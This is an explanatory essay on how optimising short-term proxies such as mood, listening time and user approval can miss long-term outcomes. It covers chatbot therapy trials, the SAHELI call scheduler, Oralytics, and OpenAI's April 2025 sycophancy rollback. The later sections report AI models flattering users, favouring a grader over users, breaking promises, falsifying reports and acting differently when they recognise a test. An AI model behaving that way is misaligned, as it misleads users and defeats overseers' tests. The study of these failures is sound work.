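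The advantage shrank because the control group kept recovering, while the users held their gains and improved slightly. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the session may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. If so, the session could be worthwhile even if its long-run effect is zero, because users had several weeks of less distress. The size of the effect is uncertain because users also saw a personal "recovery score" that the control group did not, a third of the sample was missing at one week, and the one-month survey went only to people who had finished the first day's tasks. The breakups had happened almost 18 months earlier on average, so the trial provides little evidence about the first weeks after a breakup.

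The Flourish trial found smaller benefits on more measures. By week 6, students with the app reported more positive emotion (by 0.33 SD), less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging than students without it. Their mindfulness held steady while it declined among the other students. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Most of the positive results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so some might not recur in a second trial. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third holds shares in it, although colleagues without such ties collected the data.

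The loneliness results from this trial and the warm-chatbot trial seem to conflict. One possible reason is that Flourish pushes students to do things with other people, such as complimenting someone, whereas the warm chatbots mainly provided companionship themselves. The trials differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

### After the first two months

Reviews that pool many trials also find good early results and little later evidence. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* combines 27 trials with 4,247 people and finds that chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by 0.55 standard deviations at the end of treatment. The trials varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a very large benefit to a slight harm. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites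 a meta-analysis of 32 trials that found significant short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so the lack of a significant long-term effect may reflect a shortage of data. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises another review, in which only two of 18 trials had a follow-up at three months.

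A much longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (September 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Those who kept using the chatbots as companions tended to have less contact with people and lower well-being. But only 37% answered the second survey, and the study had no randomised comparison. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, and their well-being may decline for other reasons.

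A trial of 12 short online programmes for depression, most of which did not involve a chatbot, is a better test of whether an immediate response predicts a later one. *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* (2026) randomly assigned 7,505 American adults to one of the programmes or to ten minutes of unrelated material. Nearly all the programmes gave people more hope and a stronger sense of control straight afterwards. Four weeks later, only two had reduced depression, by about 0.15 SD, and neither result remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

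Right after the session, people who had done a programme felt readier to make changes than the control group did, but after four weeks they felt less ready than the control group, by 0.05 SD. That later difference is tiny, but a designer who tuned the programmes to raise readiness on the day would have been pursuing a gain that did not last.

With 12 programmes, the researchers could calculate a trial-level association between early and late effects. For the sense of control, the correlation was 0.66, with a range of 0.13 to 0.89. For hopelessness, expectations of getting better and readiness to change, the correlations were between 0.34 and 0.55 and were not statistically significant. Each correlation is between a measure and a later reading of the same measure, so none of them shows that the measure predicts depression. Both readings also came from the same people, which can inflate the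 correlation, as it did at Zalando. A sense of control may be worth further testing as an early measure, but this is weak evidence for basing a reward on it.

### Debriefing, mentoring and exposure therapy

Psychologists have also made this mistake without software. In the 1980s and 1990s, counsellors commonly offered *debriefing* to survivors of accidents, assaults and disasters. In a single session within hours or days of the event, they talked through what had happened and how they felt, and learned what reactions to expect. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* notes that the method seemed obviously sensible and that many people still expect it.

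Randomised trials did not support debriefing. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* describes a review of 11 trials, of which six found no effect and two found harm. The trials with the longest follow-up were more likely to find harm. After a first review reached negative conclusions in 1997, most treatment guidelines came to advise against routine debriefing.

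Before-and-after records alone would have hidden the problem, because most people recover from a trauma without help. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of debriefing after traumatic events at work, at first included studies without a control group. These studies showed especially large effects, but the researchers removed them because natural recovery could explain the improvement. Four of the controlled studies found a benefit and one found harm, but together they gave no consistent evidence that debriefing helps. A chatbot company that tracks its users' distress after a bereavement or a breakup will see the same decline, whether or not the chatbot helps.

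Some harms take much longer to appear. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, tried to keep boys from disadvantaged families out of crime. The researchers matched 506 boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. For an average of five and a half years, the counsellors visited the boys at home, tutored them, took them on trips and encouraged them to attend summer camps. Many of the men later said the programme had helped them.

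Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* reports that follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no measurable effect on crime. The criminologist Joan McCord then traced nearly all the men in the 1970s, when they were in their forties. Those who had had a counsellor were doing no better than the others on any outcome and worse on several. They were more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness, to have died before 35 and, among those with any criminal record, to have committed more than one crime. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since McCord compared many outcomes. But a coin toss had decided which boys got a counsellor, so it is hard to attribute the differences to their backgrounds. There was no sign of these worse results in the eleven-year follow-up or in the men's gratitude for the programme.

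Of the several explanations McCord considered, the leading one is that the boys learned bad behaviour from each other at the summer camps. Another is that they came to depend on their counsellors and lost that support when the programme ended in 1945. This second explanation is more relevant to chatbots, because the participants who had talked to a warm version were the saddest to lose it. But they had only four weeks of mild attachment, compared with the boys' five years of mentoring, and nobody has shown that losing a chatbot does comparable damage.

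Exposure therapy, an established treatment for phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), is the opposite case because it feels bad at first and helps later. A therapist helps the patient face what they fear in steps, without escaping. Someone afraid of dogs might look at photographs of dogs, then stand across the street from one, and eventually stroke one. Fear rises during the exercises but falls over the course of treatment, as the patient learns that the feared harm doesn't come.

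Suppose a chatbot can offer someone who is afraid of dogs either reassurance or the next exercise, and uses mood right after the session as its reward. In this invented example, mood averages 7 out of 10 after reassurance and 4 after an exercise. A bandit algorithm would soon offer only reassurance, and a year later the person would still be crossing the road to avoid dogs. Menzel and colleagues see a similar risk in their field. They describe the work of changing a painful belief as "uncomfortable by design", and note that language models tend to agree with users instead of challenging them (sycophancy). Some of their participants disliked the chatbot's directness.

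Distress during a session doesn't show that a treatment is working either. Debriefing, like exposure therapy, made people revisit painful events, and it failed. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests that going over a trauma so soon may interfere with natural recovery. It also notes that counsellors gave debriefing to everyone, although only a small proportion of survivors develop PTSD. Exposure therapy is for people who already have a disorder. Mood ratings after a session would look much the same for both treatments. To find out which one a new chatbot resembles, a developer would have to compare its users, some time later, with similar people who didn't use it.

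### Eight weeks of feeling better

An eight-week symptom score differs from an early mood rating in more than timing, because it directly measures part of the outcome. Depressive symptoms matter in themselves, whereas extra heartbeats mattered to heart patients only because of what they seemed to predict. A person who has fewer depressive symptoms for eight weeks has already benefited, whatever happens next. The score becomes a proxy when someone uses it to judge how that person will do over the following year.

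How much rests on the proxy part depends on the period in question. Suppose Therabot lowers depression scores by 3.5 points compared with the waiting list throughout the first eight weeks, and that we care equally about every week of the first year. Then

average benefit over the year = (8 × 3.5 + 44 × later difference) / 52

If the difference lasts, the average benefit over the year is 3.5 points. If it disappears as soon as the trial ends, the average is about 0.5 points. If the treated group then does worse than it otherwise would have, an average loss of 0.64 points over the remaining 44 weeks, less than a fifth of the early benefit, would cancel the early gain. Nothing in the Therabot results suggests such a loss, but the trial stopped before it could have appeared.

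Developers should base how long they measure a chatbot's effects on what the chatbot is for. Early measurements may cover most of what a user wants from help with acute distress, such as in the weeks after a breakup, but eight weeks is a small part of the outcome when people talk to a chatbot every day for years.

A depression symptom score also doesn't measure the chatbot's other effects. A user could feel less depressed and still see friends less often, or rely on the chatbot for decisions they used to make alone. Rare harms are even harder to detect. Only 106 people had access to Therabot in the trial, so a crisis that affects one user in a thousand would most likely not have occurred among them.

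The choice of comparison group limits how long a trial can run. People on Therabot's waiting list got the chatbot after eight weeks, which was fair to them but ended the comparison. Later surveys of the same participants can't measure the chatbot's effect over a year, because both groups will have had it by then. Dartmouth reports that several more trials of Therabot are finishing or about to start. A trial that compares two versions of a chatbot, like the one by Kirk and colleagues, can run longer because nobody in it is waiting for treatment. A company that already runs two versions could keep some users on each for a year and send both groups the same questionnaire every few months.

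## AI-scheduled calls to mothers in India: listening time as the target

The Indian charity ARMMAN runs mMitra, a service that phones pregnant women and new mothers with recorded health messages until the child turns one. The messages last a minute or two and cover subjects such as iron tablets, vaccinations and danger signs in pregnancy. About 22% of women drop out within three months, so health workers also phone some mothers themselves to answer questions, sort out problems and encourage them to listen. There are far more mothers than the staff can phone, so from April 2022 an AI system called SAHELI ranked the mothers each week by how much a health worker's call would increase their listening.

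In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe the five-year project, which ended in summer 2025. The system had served 350,000 mothers by 2024, and until then its developers had judged it only by how much mothers listened to the calls.

### How the model decides whom to call

SAHELI is a *restless bandit*, a bandit whose options keep changing whether or not anyone chooses them. Each mother is one option, and her state each week is "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds and "not engaging" otherwise. The two possible actions are to phone her or not. The reward is 1 for each engaging mother and 0 for each of the others.

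A neural network estimates four probabilities for each mother from details such as her age, education, income and stage of pregnancy. These are her chances of engaging next week from each state, with and without a call. Finding the best schedule for thousands of mothers together would take far too much computing, so the system gives each mother her own score, the *Whittle index*, and staff phone those with the highest scores.

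Suppose a fixed bonus, counted in weeks of listening, is added to the scheduler's score for every week it doesn't call a mother. Her Whittle index is the smallest bonus at which calling her this week and not calling her are equally good. A mother for whom a call would achieve a lot has a high index, because only a large bonus would make up for skipping the call.

Take two invented mothers, Meena and Rekha, neither of whom is listening at the moment.

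| | Meena | Rekha |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of listening next week with a call | 40% | 60% |
| Once listening, chance of listening again the week after | 90% | 30% |
| Whittle index (weeks of listening) | 1.5 | 0.6 |

A call raises Meena's chance of listening next week by 0.3. If she does listen, that is worth one week immediately, plus 0.8 of a week the week after (the difference between 90% and 10%), then 0.64, and so on, which adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 weeks. Her index is therefore 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Rekha responds better to the call but soon stops listening again, so hers is 0.5 × 1 / (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.6. With one call to make, the health worker should phone Meena. A scheduler that looked only at next week would choose Rekha. (These sums assume that a call makes no difference to a mother who is already listening, and they count later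 weeks in full. The real model discounts them.)

The ranking raises listening. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, calls scheduled by an early version of the model prevented 32% of the decline in listening that occurred without calls (p = 0.044). Calling mothers in rotation prevented only 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

The developers then trained the network to produce the schedule that would lead to the most listening, rather than to make its four probabilities as accurate as possible. This method is called *decision-focused learning*. They compared the two versions in a trial with 3,000 women in each group. Women who got no calls lost a total of 1,765 weeks of listening. The older version prevented the loss of 181 weeks, and the new one prevented the loss of 560, or about one week for every three calls scheduled.

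With better training, the system raised listening more, but its reward includes no measure of health. A severely anaemic woman and a healthy one have the same index if the network predicts the same listening for both. Hearing 31 seconds of a message counts as much as hearing all of it.

### From listening to health

Health workers' calls can improve health only if they increase listening, listening increases knowledge, knowledge changes behaviour, and the new behaviour improves health. *The Elusive Path Toward Measuring Health Outcomes* (Mechael, 2019) describes a similar path for mMitra itself, in which women who receive interesting, well-timed messages will be motivated to look after themselves and seek care.

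The best evidence on the later links comes from trials that compared messages with no messages. In the mMitra trial, researchers enrolled 2,016 pregnant women in Mumbai's slums and put every fourth one in the control group. This is weaker than random assignment because staff could tell which group the next woman would join. The analysis also left out women in the message group who said they had never received the calls.

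*Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2020) compared 22 practices among the mothers. The message group did better on four, including giving birth in hospital, and worse on two. The groups did not differ significantly in taking calcium or iron tablets. The message group did better on only one of 15 measures of knowledge. The researchers could not assess the main outcome, anaemia, because too few of the women's health cards recorded a blood test.

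Results for the babies were somewhat more encouraging. *The Impact of an mHealth Voice Message Service (mMitra) on Infant Care* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2019) found that babies in the message group had higher odds of being fully vaccinated (odds ratio 1.49). They also had higher odds of weighing at least 2.5 kg at birth (1.33), but the confidence interval for that result (0.98 to 1.84) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

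A stronger trial tested Kilkari, a larger government service that had reached more than 10 million subscribers by 2019. In *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 5,095 pregnant women in Madhya Pradesh to receive up to 72 weekly messages or none.

| Outcome | Messages | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| Only breast milk for six months | 10.8% | 10.4% |
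| Breastfeeding straight after birth | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Reversible contraception since the birth | 33.7% | 30.0% |
| Either partner sterilised since the birth | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Any family planning at the time of the survey | 69.1% | 69.7% |
| Vaccines due at 10 weeks | 74.8% | 72.0% |

The messages had no detectable effect on the first outcome, which was the trial's main one. The rise in reversible contraception was statistically significant, but the share of couples using any family planning did not change. The messages seem to have led some couples to choose condoms over sterilisation, which may suit them better but is different from persuading more couples to use contraception.

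Poor listening does not fully explain the breastfeeding result. Many women missed messages, partly because 44% changed their SIM card during the trial, but about 65% of those the calls reached heard at least half of the content. To explain the result, LeFevre and colleagues cite interviews from a companion study, *Another voice in the crowd*, which found that mothers took "only breast milk" to mean that breast milk should be the baby's main food. They kept giving water and a herbal tonic called *janam ghutti*, which they did not regard as food and which older relatives recommended. Hearing more of the same message would probably not have changed this.

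The Kilkari data also show how call records can make a programme look more effective than it is. Among women who heard at least half of the breastfeeding content, 13.4% gave only breast milk, compared with 10.1% of the other women in the trial. That 3.3-point gap is an individual-level association, and the randomly assigned groups differed by only 0.4 points. The random comparison includes women who heard little, so it understates any effect on listeners. But the trial's estimate for listeners is a relative increase of 10%, with a range from a 33% fall to an 81% rise, which gives little support for an effect as large as 3.3 points.

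Neither service has shown that a change in behaviour improved health. For calcium and iron tablets, the evidence for that link comes from separate nutrition research. The link may well hold, but plausible links of this kind can fail. In Baby's First Years, cash payments led mothers to spend more on their children without a detectable gain in the children's skills at age four.

### The 2025 study of behaviour

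ARMMAN and its research partners first tried to connect the AI-scheduled calls to behaviour in a study of women who registered in 2022. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that a health worker's call increased listening by about 7 seconds per message over the next 12 messages. The main survey comparison used only women whose listening had risen after the call, which should have favoured the programme, but the difference in overall scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

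*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study designed to settle the question, randomly divided 34,453 women, in three groups by month of registration, between an arm eligible for calls and a control arm. The algorithm chose which women to phone in the first arm. The team also ran it on the control arm to identify comparable women, but didn't phone them. Listening rose by 3.6% after the calls in the first arm and fell by 8.5% in the control arm.

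Interviewers then asked the women 23 questions about knowledge, behaviour and the programme, without knowing which arm each woman was in. The table gives some of the answers for the first two registration groups.

| Answer | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
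| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1.00 |
| Took the recommended calcium in pregnancy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.99 |
| Could name the tablet that prevents anaemia | 45.7% | 43.1% | 0.47 |
| Could name the tablet that strengthens bones | 49.4% | 49.7% | 0.98 |

Dasgupta and colleagues report the first two results as improvements of 28% and 22%, although the calcium scores in the table imply 25%. They describe both improvements as statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

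The birth-weight score measures how heavy the babies were, or how heavy their mothers said they were, so the paper is wrong to present the result as a gain in knowledge. Almost every mother in both groups knew her baby's weight. The follow-up question gave credit only for answers of 2.5 kg or more, so a mother who correctly reported 2.2 kg got none.

It is hard to believe that the share of babies under 2.5 kg really fell from 23% to 16%, though this would be the study's most important finding if true. The implied odds ratio is about 1.56, so one phone call on top of the messages would have done more than the whole message service appeared to do in the earlier trial. The women also reported taking no more iron or calcium during pregnancy, which would have been the obvious way for the call to increase birth weight. Some mothers may instead have reported the weight they had learned was healthy,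 since mMitra's messages taught women in the earlier trial that a baby should weigh more than 2.5 kg. The difference could also be due to chance, or the women who got calls may have been healthier to begin with, in which case the calcium result is suspect too.

The groups could easily have differed after randomisation. The algorithm chose 4,495 women in each arm, and 3,469 in the first arm answered the health worker's call. The study compared only these women with controls, some of whom would not have answered. A woman who answers may have more free time, a more helpful family or a phone of her own. The researchers then paired women in the two arms who had nearly equal Whittle indices. But the index summarises how a call is likely to affect listening, so women with the same index can differ in health, income or willingness to answer the phone.

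The researchers left out women who missed the call because including them would dilute any effect. But 77% answered, so including the rest would only have reduced a gain of 6.2 percentage points in calcium use to about 4.8. It would also have kept more of the protection that random assignment gives.

The headline figure of 34,453 women also overstates the precision of the survey results, because only 701 women who had answered a call and 850 controls responded. After the researchers set aside the third registration group and paired the rest, about 450 to 500 women remained on each side, judging by the margins of error. A study needs about 1,250 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30%. Small studies that do find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

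The calls also raised listening in the third registration group, but survey answers there showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that these women already listened so much that a little more made no difference. This explanation is plausible, but it was made to fit the result. If it is right, the value of extra listening depends on how much a woman already listens, which the reward does not take into account.

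If the calls had no effect on any of the 23 answers, and the answers were independent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of two or more p-values below 0.05. A simple correction for 23 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and none of the results meets it.

Finally, women may say they take tablets when they don't, because they know they should. In the earlier mMitra trial, 67% of women said they had taken calcium in pregnancy, but none of their health cards recorded a prescription or supply of it. The cards were badly kept, so the women may have been right, but self-reports and records can differ widely. A woman who has recently talked to a health worker may also feel more pressure to give the approved answer.

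Even if the calcium result is real, it gives little support to listening as a proxy. Women who got calls were no better at naming the tablets, so the knowledge step in the chain appears to be missing. The extra listening was also slight, at about 89 seconds over 12 messages in the preliminary study, or roughly one more message. The conversation with the health worker seems a more likely cause, because a woman can ask about tablets and get an answer. If so, the calls helped, but not by increasing listening. The mothers who gain most from a conversation may not be the ones whose listening is easiest to raise, so a system that ranks them by listening could direct health workers to the wrong mothers.

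Because the control arm got no calls from health workers, the study can at most show that calls help, not that the AI's choice of mothers improved health more than phoning mothers at random would have. Verma and colleagues conclude that increased engagement "translates directly" into better health behaviour, which goes well beyond this evidence. They are right, though, that programmes like theirs need to track behaviour as well as listening. *Learning to Call* (2025) describes a field trial of a bandit that chooses when to place recorded calls. Its reward is the rate at which women pick up, which is even further from health than listening time.

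### A reward with a cost for later harm

Designers who can't measure a later effect can still put a guess about it into the reward, as in Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. A bandit decides before each morning and evening brushing whether to send a message. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* that a message can help the next brushing but can't harm it, so an ordinary bandit would tend to send one every time. But people who get too many messages become annoyed or stop noticing them, which makes later messages less effective.

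A fuller form of reinforcement learning could in principle learn this from experience. The first trial was to have only about 72 people with 140 decisions each, and the designers expected too little data for that. They kept the bandit and changed its reward:

reward = brushing quality − cost of the message

Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180. The penalty applies only when the app sends a message, and it has two parts. The first applies to people whose brushing quality averaged above 111 over the past week and who received messages at more than about half of the recent opportunities. The second applies to anyone who received messages at more than about 80% of them. The brushing average and the share of opportunities with messages both give more weight to recent days.

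Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's brushing quality has averaged 115 over the past week, that they got messages 60% of the time, and that the first part of the penalty for sending a message is 20. A message tonight would raise their brushing quality from 105 to 120. The reward would be 120 − 20 = 100 with the message and 105 without it, so the bandit learns not to send one in such cases, even though it would improve tonight's brushing.

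Trella and colleagues still judge the algorithm by total brushing quality, without subtracting the cost. Keeping this measure separate from the penalised reward, which is only a means of improving brushing, makes it possible to notice if the reward is badly designed. The size of the cost is the weak point, because the team tuned it in simulations built from the brushing records of 13 people who had received no messages. The designers could not learn from those records how quickly people tire of messages, so they had to assume it.

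The cost term also covers only those harms to later brushing that the designers foresaw. Like SAHELI, which counts future weeks of listening, Oralytics accounts for effects beyond the next response, but only on the same measure. Oralytics has the easier task because dentists recommend brushing itself, and the toothbrush's sensors record it directly.

### Tuning to the later outcome itself

A more direct approach is to choose the rule for sending prompts by its effect on the long-term outcome. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* develops a method for doing this with data from trials that randomise every prompt. Its motivating example is a ten-day trial for people trying to quit smoking, with up to six decisions a day about prompting. The near-term measure might be whether someone smokes the next day, while the outcome that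 matters might be whether they smoke six months later.

The method considers many possible rules, each of which gives the probability of a prompt in each situation. To estimate how people would have fared under a new rule, it takes a weighted average of the participants' final outcomes. Each participant's weight is

weight = (chance of decision 1 under the new rule / its chance in the trial) × (the same ratio for decision 2) × …

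People whose random prompts resemble those the new rule would have sent get more weight. The analyst picks the rule with the best estimated final outcome, so no one has to choose a short-term reward or a discount rate.

The weights multiply across decisions. Suppose the trial sent prompts half the time and the new rule would send them 70% of the time. Over 60 decisions, a participant who got 42 prompts would count about 26,000 times as much as one who got 30, so a few people would determine the estimate. The paper's solution is to keep the early decisions close to the trial's own randomisation and apply the new rule mainly to the later ones. This makes the estimate more stable, but the rule it evaluates is slightly different from the intended one.

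The method also learns slowly because the outcome is only known at the end, and each participant provides just one, compared with as many as 60 immediate responses.

The multiplying weights would be less of a problem for mMitra, because ARMMAN phones each mother at most once. ARMMAN could phone a random share of eligible mothers, measure the mothers' haemoglobin or supplement use some months after the birth, and learn to rank later mothers by how much a call is expected to improve that measure. Finding out which kinds of mother benefit most would take several times the 1,250 mothers per group needed to detect an average effect. A programme that has served 350,000 mothers has enough for this, but interviewers or nurses would have to reach thousands of them, whereas the phone system records listening automatically.

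## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: user approval as a training signal

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this excessive agreement and praise *sycophancy*. OpenAI started withdrawing the new version on 28 April. Before the release, both the automated tests and the live experiment with users had gone well.

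### A new reward and the tests it passed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation from that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. OpenAI updates its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

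Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the approval reward gives the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8.

| Weight on approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A change that moves a quarter of the weight onto approval leaves the frank reply ahead, so it passes when engineers test it alone. Two such changes together put the flattering reply ahead. (Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.)

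The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, which cover maths, coding, chat and personality, and users in a small live experiment seemed to like it. Some experts who tried it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

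The live experiment was a weak check because OpenAI judged the update partly by thumbs ratings, which were now also part of the reward. Training on approval, if it works, raises approval whether or not the replies are better for people. A cardiologist who gave flecainide and then looked only at the heart recorder had the same problem.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. The fault was clear by Sunday, and that night engineers changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. So other fast signals revealed the problem once many more people had the model. A milder version of the same fault might have stayed in place much longer.

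OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when live experiments look good. It also said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

### How the search for high scores changes what they mean

OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The ratings may be a fair guide to quality when an analyst uses them only to assess replies the current model already gives. Training on them is riskier because it pushes the model towards replies that score higher, and some of the highest scores may go to kinds of reply that are rare in the records.

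In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this search intensifies. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores as the ground truth instead. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against one of them. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as *over-optimisation*.

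One of their methods is simple enough to work through. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The average true score of the chosen answers follows the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The results below use invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 and are in standard deviations above the model's average answer.

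| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from ten answers achieves most of the possible gain, but choosing from 60,000 loses a third of that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log d replacing d inside the bracket. Larger reward models and more comparison data reduced the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a very similar curve for methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, although it treated GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth.

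Developers can't look up how much optimisation is safe. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus an error that varies just as much, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better, because the search partly selects for errors that raise the score. Simple random error of this kind makes the gain smaller than it looks but doesn't turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep giving them higher scores even after extra words stop helping. Meta's chatbots, which learned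 to say "bye" when trained on hearts, may have gone wrong in a similar way.

The curve describes a reward model that departs from the judgement it imitates. In the GPT-4o update, users' judgement was also a poor guide to what benefited them. Users in the live experiment apparently liked the new version, so even a perfect predictor of their ratings would have rewarded flattery. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that people may approve of something that isn't what they really want. Collecting more thumbs ratings would make a reward model more accurate at predicting approval, but approval would still be a poor measure of benefit.

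### Later versions that sided with the grader

The models in the 2022 study were too weak to manipulate the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's output, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches newer models to aim for whatever the grader rewards. This is hard to tell from behaviour alone, because such a model acts just like one that aims for what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the same things.

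The researchers therefore set the grader's preferences against the users'. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies then write code in whichever style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The team first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, and in most cases it identified the right party.

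Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more than earlier versions did, whether it conflicted with the preference of users or of OpenAI's leadership. The versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

The team also ran a test in which honesty conflicts with finishing the task. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can complete its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped what the grader rewards with what the leaders want.

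| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when honesty appeared advantageous, but far less honest when it didn't. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

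The evidence is limited. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small and the results were mixed. The documents also made the early version keep its promise more often whichever grader they described, so their effect went beyond teaching it about the grader. The tests used unreleased versions on coding tasks, and a model trained on users' ratings might behave differently in ordinary chat. If the tendency does carry over, the sycophancy tests that OpenAI has added would be less reliable, because a chatbot could answer frankly when tested and still flatter its users. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognised a test and chose the answer they predicted its graders would favour.

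### What people approve of and what it does to them

OpenAI's accounts don't measure how the April version affected people's lives. The closest experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studied how 2,405 Americans responded to advice about personal conflicts. In two of the three experiments, people imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and the chatbot took one side or the other.

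People who got the endorsing replies were less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. They were also surer that they had been right. Yet they rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the two experiments with published figures for it they were 13% more inclined to come back for similar advice. A developer who compared these two chatbots by user ratings would have released the one that made people less willing to make up. (The researchers assigned people to the versions at random.)

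However, the outcome was an intention that people reported straight after reading or chatting, and nobody followed up to see who apologised. The letters that participants wrote to the other person are a little closer to behaviour. Half of the participants who received endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with three-quarters of the rest. The effect was smallest in the real conflicts, where some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Because there was no neutral chatbot for comparison, some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

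A friendly tone made no detectable difference to people's willingness to repair the conflict. The four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots is therefore weak evidence about flattery. A developer could keep the friendly tone and remove the automatic agreement.

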